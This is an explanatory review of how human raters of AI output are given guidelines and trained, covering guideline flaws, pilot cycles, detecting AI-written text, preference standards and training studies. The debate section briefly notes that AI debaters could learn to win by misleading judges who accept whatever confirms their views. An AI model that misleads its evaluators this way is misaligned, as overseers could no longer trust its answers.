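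The surgical image results suggest that well-chosen examples are worth including, but the risk is a reason to choose them carefully. A developer can include one pair in which the longer answer is better and another in which the shorter one is, and explain each choice. Adding more examples may not be enough. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the examples, although those datasets had relatively many examples.

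Parmar and colleagues also suggest giving each worker a different random sample from a varied pool of examples. With raters, this would have another benefit, because anything they accidentally learned from the examples would differ from person to person. But raters would share less of a common standard, so the core rules would have to be the same for everyone.

Instructions can also bias raters through what they reveal. The invented film-review guideline tells raters that the first summary is the human-written reference and the other three come from a model. Ruan and colleagues warn that this could lead raters to see the reference as better. They fix this by showing all four summaries in random order.

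### Flaws in published guidelines

Flaws of this sort are common. Ruan and colleagues collected 227 guidelines from papers at three language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2022, in which people had evaluated machine-written text. They found flaws in 77% of them. (Only about 30% of the papers with human evaluation had released their guidelines at all.) They sorted the flaws into eight types:

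| Type of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Ethical issues | The guideline ignores matters such as privacy or cultural sensitivity. |
| Unconscious bias | The wording or layout favours certain results. |
| Ambiguous definition | Raters can interpret the task in more than one way. |
| Unclear rating | The criteria or the points on the scale have no definition. |
| Edge cases | No rule covers unusual items, such as ties. |
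| Prior knowledge | Raters need knowledge or tools that the guideline doesn't explain. |
| Inflexible instructions | The procedure is needlessly complex or rigid. |
| Others | Any other flaw, such as an incomplete guideline. |

The most common flaws were ambiguous definitions and unclear ratings. Two students checked each guideline for flaws, and a third settled disagreements. Their chance-corrected agreement was a respectable 0.72. Although 77% of the guidelines had flaws, this does not mean that most human evaluations reached wrong results. Ruan and colleagues did not measure how many rating errors the flaws caused, and some flaws, such as failing to mention consent, may not affect accuracy.

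Adding a rule for every edge case can close gaps in a guideline, but it also makes the guideline longer and more rigid, and raters may forget rules they seldom need.

The list has since been used in developing AI models. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how Thomson Reuters built a language model for legal, tax and news work, and recommend screening each guideline for the eight flaws before any expert reads it. In their procedure, a language model drafts the guideline, a person revises it, and a language model then checks for remaining flaws. They keep a person in the process partly because they don't trust a model alone to notice ethical problems or bias. When Ruan and colleagues tested automatic screening in 2024, the models often missed flaws or reported flaws that weren't there, but those models are now several generations old.

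### How teams revise a guideline

Even a well-screened guideline will have gaps that appear only when people use it. Teams usually find them with a pilot, in a cycle that Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, describe as standard practice in text annotation. With details from other projects, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a small set of items. The team behind *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50. Chen and colleagues recommend a varied set with many edge cases, since easy items reveal few gaps.
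2. Have two or more people label every item on their own. If they confer first, they may agree even though the guideline left the question open.
3. Measure their agreement and list the items on which they differ.
4. Discuss each of these items to find out whether someone slipped, the rule was unclear, or the item lacked the necessary information.
5. Revise the guideline where the rule was unclear, and repeat with new items until agreement is high enough. New items are a fairer test, because people remember what they decided about the old ones.

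After the pilot, the raters label the full set independently. Chen and colleagues then send only the disputed items back for discussion, with a neutral expert to break deadlocks. This saves time, but items on which everyone made the same mistake are never reviewed. The cycle as a whole has the same weakness, because it counts agreement as success even if the team has agreed on a bad rule.

Chen and colleagues call skipping the pilot the most common cause of low agreement, but they are judging from experience, and there are few good measurements of what the cycle achieves. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* gives one argument that the cycle works. After the revisions, five people labelled each item, and all five chose different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper presents as a sign that the guideline was clear. This is weak evidence, because a rule with two plausible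 readings would split the raters between only two labels, and this measure would not detect that.

In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), annotators split German administrative documents into individual facts. After several rounds of detailed guidelines, they still disagreed about how finely to divide the text. Two people independently labelled only three of the documents, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that some standards are hard to put into words.

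The most detailed evidence comes from *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Two experts labelled tutors' actions in transcripts of mathematics lessons, using 29 types of teaching move. Every week for six months, they labelled new material separately, discussed their differences until they agreed, and revised their labelling rules. The researchers then gave the first and last versions of the rules to six language models. The models' combined labels matched the experts' labels 53.4% of the time with the first version and 57.8% with the last.

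That is a small improvement for six months' work, though the figures may understate it. Once the experts had agreed on a label, they did not change it, so the final rules may contradict some of the earlier labels. Also, the readers were models, and people might have gained more or less from the same revisions.

### Does a model's mistake reveal an unclear rule?

A developer could test a draft guideline on AI models before paying any raters, since models are fast and cheap to run. If the models' mistakes reliably showed which rules were unclear, this test would replace much of the pilot with human raters.

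Kim and colleagues had three families of models mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in medical abstracts, first with brief instructions and then with the guidelines originally written for people. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses names or marks too many. Every model scored higher with the guidelines on every dataset, and on one set of disease names GPT-5 rose from 0.46 to 0.73. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had the medical knowledge but lacked the dataset's conventions, such as whether to mark each condition in a list of symptoms.

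Longer instructions can help a great deal when they contain conventions that a reader couldn't guess. This may be partly why they did not help with the surgical images, where most people can recognise an instrument from a short description. The results may also differ because some of the annotators did not read the whole guideline, whereas the models did.

Kim and colleagues then had the models revise the guidelines. A model labelled ten abstracts, found its most frequent type of disagreement with the correct labels, wrote a general rule to fix it, and tried again. In one case, the new rule reduced a common type of missed disease name from seven instances to one. But rules written to fix one problem also caused new false positives, and the overall gain on separate abstracts was typically only 0.01 to 0.03.

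The same experiments show why a model's mistake is poor evidence that a guideline is flawed. With identical guidelines, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.55 on the disease names and its ordinary model scored 0.29, so the difference came from the models. Models can also interpret the same label differently. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to between 10% and 20% of items, even when both came from the same family.

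Disagreement among several models is a better guide to difficult cases than one model's mistake, because it does not depend on a single model's weaknesses. He and colleagues scored disagreement from 0, when all six models chose the same label, to 1, when all six chose different ones, with a three-three split scoring about 0.39. When a language model rewrote the rules using only the high-scoring cases, accuracy did not improve (53.1%, compared with 53.4% before). Accuracy rose to 64.9% when the two experts labelled 120 of these cases and explained their reasons, and a model used this feedback to revise the rules. The disagreements helped locate the difficult cases, but the models could not infer which answers the experts wanted.

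The experts spent less than three hours each on this, and the result was better than their own six-month revision. But the comparison makes the shortcut look better than it is, because the experts had already spent months discussing the same kinds of cases. He and colleagues also drew all 120 cases from those the models disagreed on, so they can't show that a random selection would have worked less well.

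People often disagree about the same items that models disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) therefore warns against treating every difference between a model and a person as the model's error, since the text or the rule may be ambiguous. A developer can check by giving the item to a few people who have read the guideline but not discussed it. If they also disagree, the rule probably needs revising, and if they agree on the expected answer, the model probably misread the rule. Agreement among models doesn't prove that a rule is clear, because models with similar training may fill a gap in it the same way.

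## Does training raters of AI output make them more accurate?

Training can make raters more accurate, but the gains in experiments range from large to none. The better results come from training in which raters find out whether each judgement was right and learn a standard they can apply easily. A few minutes of practice barely improves accuracy on a hard task, and even a semester of teaching may not make up for an unclear guideline.

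Few studies compare trained and untrained raters of AI output. Several of these ask raters to tell machine-written text from human text, a task that developers seldom give them. Every item has a known answer, so researchers can measure accuracy as well as agreement.

### A few minutes of training

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowdworkers to judge whether a person or a machine had written each of five short texts. The texts were stories, local news articles and recipes. Workers who saw texts by OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw texts by its successor, GPT-3 (2020), were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. The GPT-3 group called about 65% of the texts human, although only half were, and cited the same features, such as spelling mistakes, as evidence of both human and machine authorship.

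The researchers then recruited another 1,170 people for the GPT-3 task and gave each of them one of three short preparations:

- **Instructions** told workers to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- **Examples** gave workers three practice texts. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a short explanation.
- **Comparison** paired each practice text with one from the opposite source that had the same opening. Workers guessed which was the machine's, then saw the answer and explanation.

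Clark and colleagues call all three "training", but the instructions are not interactive.

| Preparation | Pay per worker | Correct answers | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 49% |
| Examples | $1.75 | 55% | 65% |
| Comparison | $2.25 | 53% | 53% |

Only the examples improved accuracy significantly, and only when the results for all three kinds of text were combined. Accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but none of these gains was significant on its own. Overall, the examples helped a worker judge about one more text in every 20 correctly.

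Workers who had practised with examples marked 65% of their answers "definitely", up from 50%, but their accuracy rose by only five points. A developer who gives extra weight to confident judgements could therefore lose some of the benefit of the training.

The workers did learn some of what the training taught. In a sample of their explanations, the share of remarks about content doubled to 50%, and the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. They also became more willing to call a text machine-written. But although content is a better guide than form, focusing on it did not tell them whether a text was machine-written, and their chance-corrected agreement stayed at 0.11 or below.

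Three practice texts are very little training, and the researchers did not randomly assign workers to training, since the untrained workers came from the earlier experiment. Clark and colleagues still recommend examples for short tasks, and suggest that longer training of qualified raters might work better. They had also asked workers to rewrite machine text to make it sound more human, but fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and the researchers rejected more than half of the work.

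### Feedback after every answer

A later experiment gave people more chances to learn. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, a person wrote one passage, and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote the other by continuing the same source text. The researchers randomly assigned participants to find out whether they were right either after each pair or only at the end.

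Immediate feedback significantly improved accuracy, even though the researchers never explained which features to look for. It also helped participants judge when they were likely to be right. Those who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident, but this problem largely disappeared in the feedback group. By contrast, Clark and colleagues' examples raised confidence more than accuracy.

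The number of practice items may explain part of the difference. Three examples can correct one or two false beliefs, such as the belief that machines can't write stories, but with 17, a person can test an idea, find that it's wrong and try another. Participants in the Czech study started with mistaken ideas about how rigid and how readable AI text would be, and had time to discover their mistakes.

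But all the machine text came from one version of one model, at a setting that makes its output as predictable as possible. Participants may have learned that model's patterns rather than a general skill. Similarly, feedback on one model's typical mistakes may not help raters compare answers from the next model.

### What long experience adds

People with much more exposure to AI writing can be far more accurate at identifying it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether articles came from American newspapers and magazines or from a model given the same titles. The five who often used AI for writing and editing were correct about 95% of the time, compared with about 52% for the four who rarely or never used it for writing. None of the nine received training or feedback.

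Each of the five then judged 240 more articles, including some by other models and some designed to avoid detection. Individually, they were right about 91% of the time on average, but their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Their errors overlapped little because they noticed different things, such as overused words, the flow of an article or quotations that all sounded alike. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been wrong on one or two articles, so pooling their judgments worked about as well as could be expected.

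This does not prove that experience made them accurate. The researchers started with five people, found that one was almost perfect, and recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, so recruiting people who often use AI for writing seems to be a good way to find skilled raters. But people who are already good at judging prose may be more likely to take up work that involves writing with AI. The 95% is also not directly comparable with Clark and colleagues' 55%, because whole articles contain more clues than texts of about 100 words.

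The less experienced freelancers looked at some of the same features as the experts but drew the wrong conclusions from them. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused. The freelancers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the machines were more grammatical. Training could teach facts like these, and Russell and colleagues expect it to help even the experts, since each of them missed clues that others caught.

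They did test whether written rules could convey this knowledge, but on a model instead of people. They compiled the experts' clues into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, which then detected 76% of the AI articles, up from 71%, but also wrongly flagged 8.7% of the human ones, up from 6.7%. The 76% is still well below the 99% that the experts detected by majority vote. The guidebook might help a person more than it helped GPT-4o, but the result suggests that much of the experts' skill was hard to write down.

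Experience can also go out of date. One expert detected at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer model, and then none of the articles o1-Pro wrote to sound human. The expert had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. The other four experts still did well, but this case is a reason to keep testing trained raters as models change.

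Ordinary readers still find it hard to detect machine-written text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts, some written by models from six families, and participants could not tell the machine-written texts from the human ones. Knowledge of the subject predicted accuracy better than political views did, and fatigue made it harder to keep detecting machine text. This is compatible with Russell and colleagues' result because they selected unusually skilled people.

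### Two standards for the same comparison

The question of who wrote a text has one right answer, but a rater who compares two attempts at a task may first have to choose a standard. One attempt may have achieved more so far, while the other is in a better position to finish. The method that learns from the rater's choice relies on an assumption about which of these the rater was judging.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this problem with a simple game in which a vehicle drives across a grid towards a goal. Participants compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long. The researchers tried to make them judge by one of two standards:

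- **Partial return** is the total reward collected along the path. A higher partial return is better.
- **Regret** is how far the path falls short of the best possible play. A lower regret is better.

Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. The goal is five moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 5, or 45. Path A picks up a coin but ends six moves from the goal. Path B goes straight towards the goal and ends two moves from it.

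| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of three moves | −3 | −3 |
| Coins collected | 1 | 0 |
| **Partial return** | **−2** | **−3** |
| Best possible score from here on | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final total | 42 | 45 |
| **Regret** (45 minus the final total) | **3** | **0** |

Path A has the higher partial return, and path B has the lower regret. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time if the scores are partial returns, and B 95% of the time if they are based on regret.

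Suppose a rater sensibly chooses B, but the learning method assumes partial return. The method treats the choice as evidence that B collected more reward. Because the paths have the same number of moves and differ only in A's coin, the method lowers its estimate of the coin's value. Enough choices like this would teach the system, falsely, that coins are harmful, even though the rater made no mistake.

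Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this matters less for most language model training today, where raters judge single answers and the two standards usually coincide. They expect it to matter more when raters compare parts of longer tasks. For example, a rater might have to compare two AI agents halfway through a programming job, when one has finished more features and the other has laid a better foundation.

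### Four ways to change how people judge

The researchers taught every participant the game's scoring rules, so they could calculate which path each standard favoured. They compared people who received an intervention with a control group. The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended standard, and whether rewards learned from those choices led to good play more often than those learned from the control group's.

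| Intervention | Intended standard | Control group | With intervention | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then rating a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
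| Rewording the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

**Showing the quantities.** While participants compared paths, the screen displayed each path's partial return or its regret. Each condition had 39 to 43 participants, who each judged 35 to 50 pairs. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their choices moved strongly towards whichever measure was on the screen. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the rewards and not need raters.

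**Training.** Ten people in each condition judged 50 pairs each. Those in the training conditions went through these steps first:

1. They learned how to calculate the quantity, practised on several paths and received feedback.
2. They compared six pairs without guidance on how to choose.
3. They learned the rule for choosing and saw a detailed example.
4. They compared six more pairs, and after each one found out whether they were right and why.
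5. They learned which mistakes to avoid, such as choosing a path merely because it might score more later when the standard was partial return.
6. They compared a last six pairs with feedback, then began the real task, which had none.

Raters trained to judge by partial return and raters trained to judge by regret both followed their standard significantly more often than the control group. The gain was 22 points for partial return but only 7 for regret, partly because untrained people already leaned towards regret.

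The groups differed in the questions they answered as well as in their training. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the trained groups answered questions that named the standard they had been taught, such as which path had the highest "score so far". Some of the effect may come from this wording. The researchers also replaced participants who failed checks of attention and understanding, which removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and 1 of 11 from the regret group. The final groups may therefore have differed in ability, even though the original assignment was random.

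Other participants had the same training with the delivery vehicle but then judged paths in a space game with different rewards. This test is closer to practice, because developers can teach raters a standard on examples with known answers but need them to rate new ones. Training on partial return transferred well to the new game, while training on regret did not transfer at all.

**Rewording the question.** In this experiment, nine people per condition received no training in either standard. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return by about 10 points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Changing the question takes much less time than training, which roughly doubled the length of the study, but its effect on partial return was less than half as large.

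Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle had ended up. Instead, the question significantly moved their choices towards regret, which measures the decision regardless of luck. The question about decision-making was meant to do that, but it had no significant effect. The researchers chose the wording by voting among themselves, and a pilot with a few raters might have caught the problem.

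### Why better judgements did not always improve the rewards

After training, people followed partial return (the sum of the rewards along a path) far more closely, yet the rewards learned from their choices were worse, probably because of the pairs of paths they compared. When both paths have three moves, adding the same amount to the value of every move leaves the difference between them unchanged. Suppose the learning method wrongly gives each move +1 instead of −1. Path A's total rises from −2 to 4 and path B's from −3 to 3, so A is still one point ahead, and the raters' choices fit the wrong rewards as well as the right ones. But if every move earns a point, the best strategy may be to drive around forever instead of reaching the goal.

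Pairs in which one path reaches the goal early can expose this error, because the two paths then have different numbers of moves. The researchers had generated most pairs from random moves, and too few included a path that reached the goal early. When they added 50 such pairs and labelled them by formula, learning from partial return improved for every group. The raters had learned their standard, but the original pairs did not contain enough information to make their choices useful.

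In the new game, by contrast, training people in regret did not change how often they followed that standard, but the rewards learned from their feedback still led to good play more often than the control group's. The researchers judged this difference from graphs and did not test it for significance. Each condition again had only ten people, so the result is weak evidence that the training helped in a way the other measures did not detect.

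### Training can tire raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret did not carry over because learning a difficult calculation and then a second game exhausted people. Participants had to work out the best possible finish from the end of each path to apply regret, but only had to add up points to apply partial return.

A survey gives this explanation some support. On a scale where 7 meant very difficult to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also rated its own skill at the calculation lower, 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. But 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, so difficulty with the calculation may have mattered more than tiredness. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already followed regret on 73% of the pairs.

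The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it. That seems reasonable, since untrained people came close to the standard without arithmetic. A developer could also leave a break between training and rating, which this experiment did not include.

Fatigue is a particular concern if it biases many raters in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort preference labels, and that reward models then learn the distortion. Tired raters might, for example, all rely more on length or formatting because these are quick to check. If so, a longer training session could reduce one systematic error but add this one by tiring the raters.

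### Is following a standard the same as being accurate?

The percentages in the game experiments measure how well people followed a standard. Whether following the standard makes their judgements more accurate depends on what the developer wants to learn from them.

One argument for teaching raters a standard is that a judgement is useful only if the developer interprets it as the rater meant it. In the path example, an honest choice of B misled a method that assumed partial return. A rater who knew the question was about points collected so far would choose A, and the method would learn the coin's true value. The rater's view of what matters in the game would not have changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves.

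But this training may lead people to choose paths they think are worse. When the researchers asked how often participants agreed with the standard they had learned, those trained in regret averaged 6.3 out of 7 and those trained in partial return only 4.2. This does little harm in the game, because the researchers know the true rewards and can check what the method learns, but a developer who trains raters of real AI answers has no such check. If the standard leaves out something important, all the trained raters will leave it out too, and their high agreement will hide the error.

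It may often be better to change the learning method than to train the raters. Untrained people followed regret more often than partial return in every experiment that compared the two, so a method that assumes people choose by regret would fit more of their choices. The researchers note that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with. Training raters to match partial return makes more sense when a developer has to use it for that reason.

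### Better information at the moment of judging

In real work, developers can't show raters the regret of each path, but they can give them other kinds of help. Liu and colleagues, who built the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, tested this by having the same annotators make preference comparisons of AI answers under three conditions. In the simplest, annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. In another, they also saw a language model's notes on the task, the qualities a good answer should have, and guidelines for judging it. In the full version, they could also use search engines and leading language models.

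The researchers used each set of labels to improve the same initial reward model and measured how much its benchmark score changed. The notes and guidelines raised the score by 1.1 points, and the full version raised it by 3.2. The three sets of comparisons were similar but not identical, and reward models trained on them before the test differed by up to 0.6 points. The full version's advantage is therefore more convincing than that of the notes and guidelines alone.

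The annotators consulted language models rather than receiving training, so they may not have become any better at judging without help. They may also have adopted opinions from the models' output. Still, the result suggests that some errors occur because raters lack information, such as a disputed date, that they could look up but would not learn through practice.

### Feedback from the people who set the task

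In longer projects, much of the training consists of comments on raters' work. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. Seven internal annotators could message the researchers and meet them by video. Forty external annotators worked for an outside company, whose representative relayed all questions and comments.

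The annotators wrote conversations for testing AI systems that answer from documents. They asked questions, checked the documents the system had found, and corrected its answers. The researchers wanted difficult questions, so it was a good sign when a higher share of answers needed correcting.

In a pilot, both groups asked questions that were too easy. The internal annotators corrected about 41% of the answers and the external ones about 28%. The researchers then gave both groups feedback and better examples, and added hints and a checklist to the software. In the main task, the shares rose to about 92% and 71%, and the gap between the groups grew from 13 to 21 points. The outside company had already rejected 309 of its 800 conversations, which probably raised the external figure.

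Reviewers later accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's. This comparison favours the internal group, because the reviewers were internal annotators. Internal annotators also had more experience and were paid by the hour, while external annotators were paid only for accepted conversations and so had a reason to work quickly. Internal annotators spent 60 to 75 minutes on each conversation, and external annotators spent 30 to 45.

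Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study, and it can't separate the effect of direct feedback from those of pay, experience and time. Writing conversations is also different from rating them. But direct contact seems to have had a clear practical benefit, because the internal annotators' questions revealed problems that the external annotators were also having but had not reported. The researchers used what they learned to improve the instructions for everyone.

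### When a semester is not enough

More training does not guarantee high agreement. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) taught 24 linguistics students to label opinions and feelings in transcripts of TED talks, through a semester of lessons, homework and practice in pairs. The students decided whether each sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it conveyed an emotion, judged a person's behaviour or assessed a thing.

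The students' average chance-corrected agreement on whether a sentence was evaluative was 0.38. Their agreement on the type of evaluation was between 0.19 and 0.23, which the researchers considered too low for training a reliable classifier. In the talks about entertainment, the students agreed with each other relatively well, but agreement fell sharply when an experienced researcher's labels were added, apparently because the students had learned to make some of the same mistakes.

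The study had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a great deal even though agreement was low. The students were not native English speakers, and the researchers suspect that fatigue and lack of interest contributed to the low agreement. The students also did not have time to meet after labelling to resolve their disagreements.

But some of the disagreement came from the guideline. One speaker said, "I think it's been a weird 100 years." One student labelled this an assessment of a thing (the years), and another labelled it a judgement of behaviour. The researchers prefer the first label but accept that the sentence could also imply criticism of what people did in those years. Students had to label the overall meaning, but the guideline didn't specify whether to label what a sentence stated or what it implied. Even students with excellent English disagreed for this reason.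 Imamovic and colleagues recommend that future guidelines settle the point before labelling starts.

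## What has rater training achieved in other fields?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell asked whether people could learn to better judge arguments made by AI systems. They were encouraged by superforecasters, amateurs who for years predicted world events better than many professionals. Part of that skill came from methods that other people could learn, so Irving and Askell suggested that researchers might find, train or assemble "superjudges" too.

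For decades, employers, medical schools and intelligence agencies have tested ways to train people's judgement. Most of the gains were small to moderate, and several trials with doctors showed no gain. Practice with feedback has the best record, and warning people about common mistakes is among the least effective methods.

### Why a small gain might matter

Irving and Askell were thinking of debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which system gave the most true and useful information. A judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief could reach answers they would not have found alone. But if the judge accepts whatever confirms their existing views, the systems learn to win by misleading the judge.

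Irving and Askell therefore suggested that debate may help judges above some threshold of ability but worsen the answers of those below it. They called this "only intuition" and named two ways it could be wrong. The range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

When a majority vote decides between two answers, small changes in each voter's accuracy matter most near 50%. Suppose 101 people vote independently. If each has a 48% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 34% of the time. If training raises each person's chance to 52%, the majority is right about 66% of the time. The same four-point gain would make almost no difference to a group that started at 70%, because its majority would already be right nearly every time. If debate works in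 a similar way, the value of training depends heavily on how good people are at judging before they are trained. Irving and Askell said only experiments could show how good they are.

### Teaching a shared standard

The best-tested method comes from workplaces, where managers and assessors rate how well people do their jobs. Frame-of-reference training aims to make all the raters apply the same standard. American researchers used one version with students between 2007 and 2012. The students had to rate executives who were playing a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate. The training took about 45 minutes:

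1. The trainer handed out the rating scales and read aloud the definition of each quality, such as leadership or decisiveness, and of the points on its scale.
2. The trainer discussed behaviour that would earn different scores. Stating the purpose of the meeting and asking for the employee's views, for example, were signs of leadership.
3. The students watched and scored a practice video of someone who did well on some qualities and badly on others.
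4. They compared their scores on a whiteboard and discussed them.
5. The trainer gave the target score for each quality and explained the reasons for it.

The students then rated two new videos. Three experienced assessors had already scored these separately and agreed on a final score, so "accuracy" in this research means closeness to expert opinion. For the Reddit summaries, a trainer could define "capturing the essence", show some summaries that do it well and others that do it badly, have raters score a new one, and explain the researchers' score.

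Rater error training is an older approach that teaches people to recognise common faults in ratings. One is leniency, which means scoring everybody too high. Another is the halo effect, in which one impressive quality raises a person's scores for all the others. This training does reduce such patterns, but it can also make ratings less accurate, as Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019) explain in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*

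Suppose an employee deserves 4 out of 5 on each of three qualities. A rater who gives 4, 4 and 4 is right, but the identical scores look like the halo effect. If a warning about this effect leads the rater to give 5, 4 and 3 instead, the scores no longer look suspicious, but two of the three are wrong.

Warnings about length could have the same effect on raters of AI answers. If longer answers are usually better, a rater who switched from always choosing the longer answer to always choosing the shorter one would be right less often. Raters need to know what makes an answer good, as well as which habit to be wary of.

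### How large are the gains at work?

Woehr and Huffcutt's *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994) combined the results of the early experiments. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations, a unit based on how much raters normally differ. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater was more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters.

Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis in *Rater training revisited* with more than four times as many studies and found a smaller gain of 0.50 standard deviations. At that size, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters, and a randomly chosen trained rater would be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one about 64% of the time. The later estimate deserves more weight because it includes far more studies.

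Roch and colleagues also found that the training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others. One of the biggest gains was in a measure that depends on whether a rater puts people in the right order on each quality. This is encouraging for preference comparisons, where raters only have to put responses in order.

Some of the activities in frame-of-reference training may contribute more than others. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested the activities separately, using a stricter control group than earlier experiments had. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice improved it further. The lessons about the standard made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate. A developer who judged this training by agreement alone would therefore overestimate the value of the lessons.

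Rosales Sánchez and colleagues compared different kinds of training, first with 85 students and then with 42 employees. People who had learned about rating errors knew more about biases afterwards, but the task performance ratings closest to the experts' came from people whose programme combined error training with definitions, a shared standard and observation skills. The student groups were small (15 to 19 people), and students chose sessions to suit their timetables, so differences between the groups could have affected the results. Everyone also got better at noticing events in a film each time they took the test, whatever their training, which shows why a study needs an untrained group.

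### Why did training fail with doctors?

Senior doctors often watch trainees with patients and score their performance. Researchers at an American medical centre randomly assigned 31 of these doctors to attend a training workshop either immediately or after the final test. The workshop combined frame-of-reference training, error training and practice in observation. Four weeks later, both groups scored videos of trainees with patients.

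The researchers measured how consistently the doctors scored the same trainees, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Consistency rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the trained group and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the group still waiting for training. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and training did not improve accuracy either. But after all the doctors had attended the workshop, their average confidence in using the form had risen from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 6. A developer therefore can't rely on raters' confidence after a course as evidence that the course worked.

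A study of surgeons found a similar result. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them score trainees who were stitching and tying knots. The training had no significant effect. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Weitz and colleagues (2014) in which physicians took a 90-minute workshop where they scored and discussed four videos. When they later scored medical students' physical examinations, their scores were stricter than those of untrained physicians but no closer to an expert panel's.

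These trials were so small that they could have missed a real effect. With 31 people, a simple comparison of two averages would detect a gain of 0.50 standard deviations only a little over a quarter of the time. If training had that effect, three trials with 31, 47 and 21 raters would all miss it about a third of the time. So the null results make it less likely that training helps doctors as much as it helps workplace raters, but they do not rule it out. In the first trial, though, the untrained group improved more than the trained group.

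Some rater training in medicine appears to have worked very well. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*, raters scored junior doctors' teaching. Training raised their consistency from 0.04 to 0.64 and also improved their exact agreement with an expert's ratings. The initial 0.04 means the raters had almost no common standard before training, so there was a lot to teach them.

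Experience may explain part of this contrast. Between 60% and 77% of the American students who rated the sales managers had never rated anyone's performance before. Senior doctors already have their own ideas of good work, and *Workplace-based assessment* suggests that training often disappoints because it teaches the rating form without addressing those ideas. The paper recommends frame-of-reference training because it makes raters discuss their own standards. But the surgeons in Maniar's trial received this kind of training, so it is not a reliable remedy.

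Developers increasingly need specialists to judge difficult answers, and the results from medicine may be a better guide to how training affects specialists than the results from students. A lawyer or doctor probably already has firm views about what makes a good answer, so an hour of examples may change them less than it would change a newcomer's.

### An hour of forecasting lessons

Unlike ratings of job performance, forecasts can be checked against a definite answer. From 2011 to 2015, American intelligence agencies ran tournaments in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test before a given date. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned forecasters on their own team to receive training or no training.

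The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, adjust their forecasts sensibly when news arrived, and watch for common biases.

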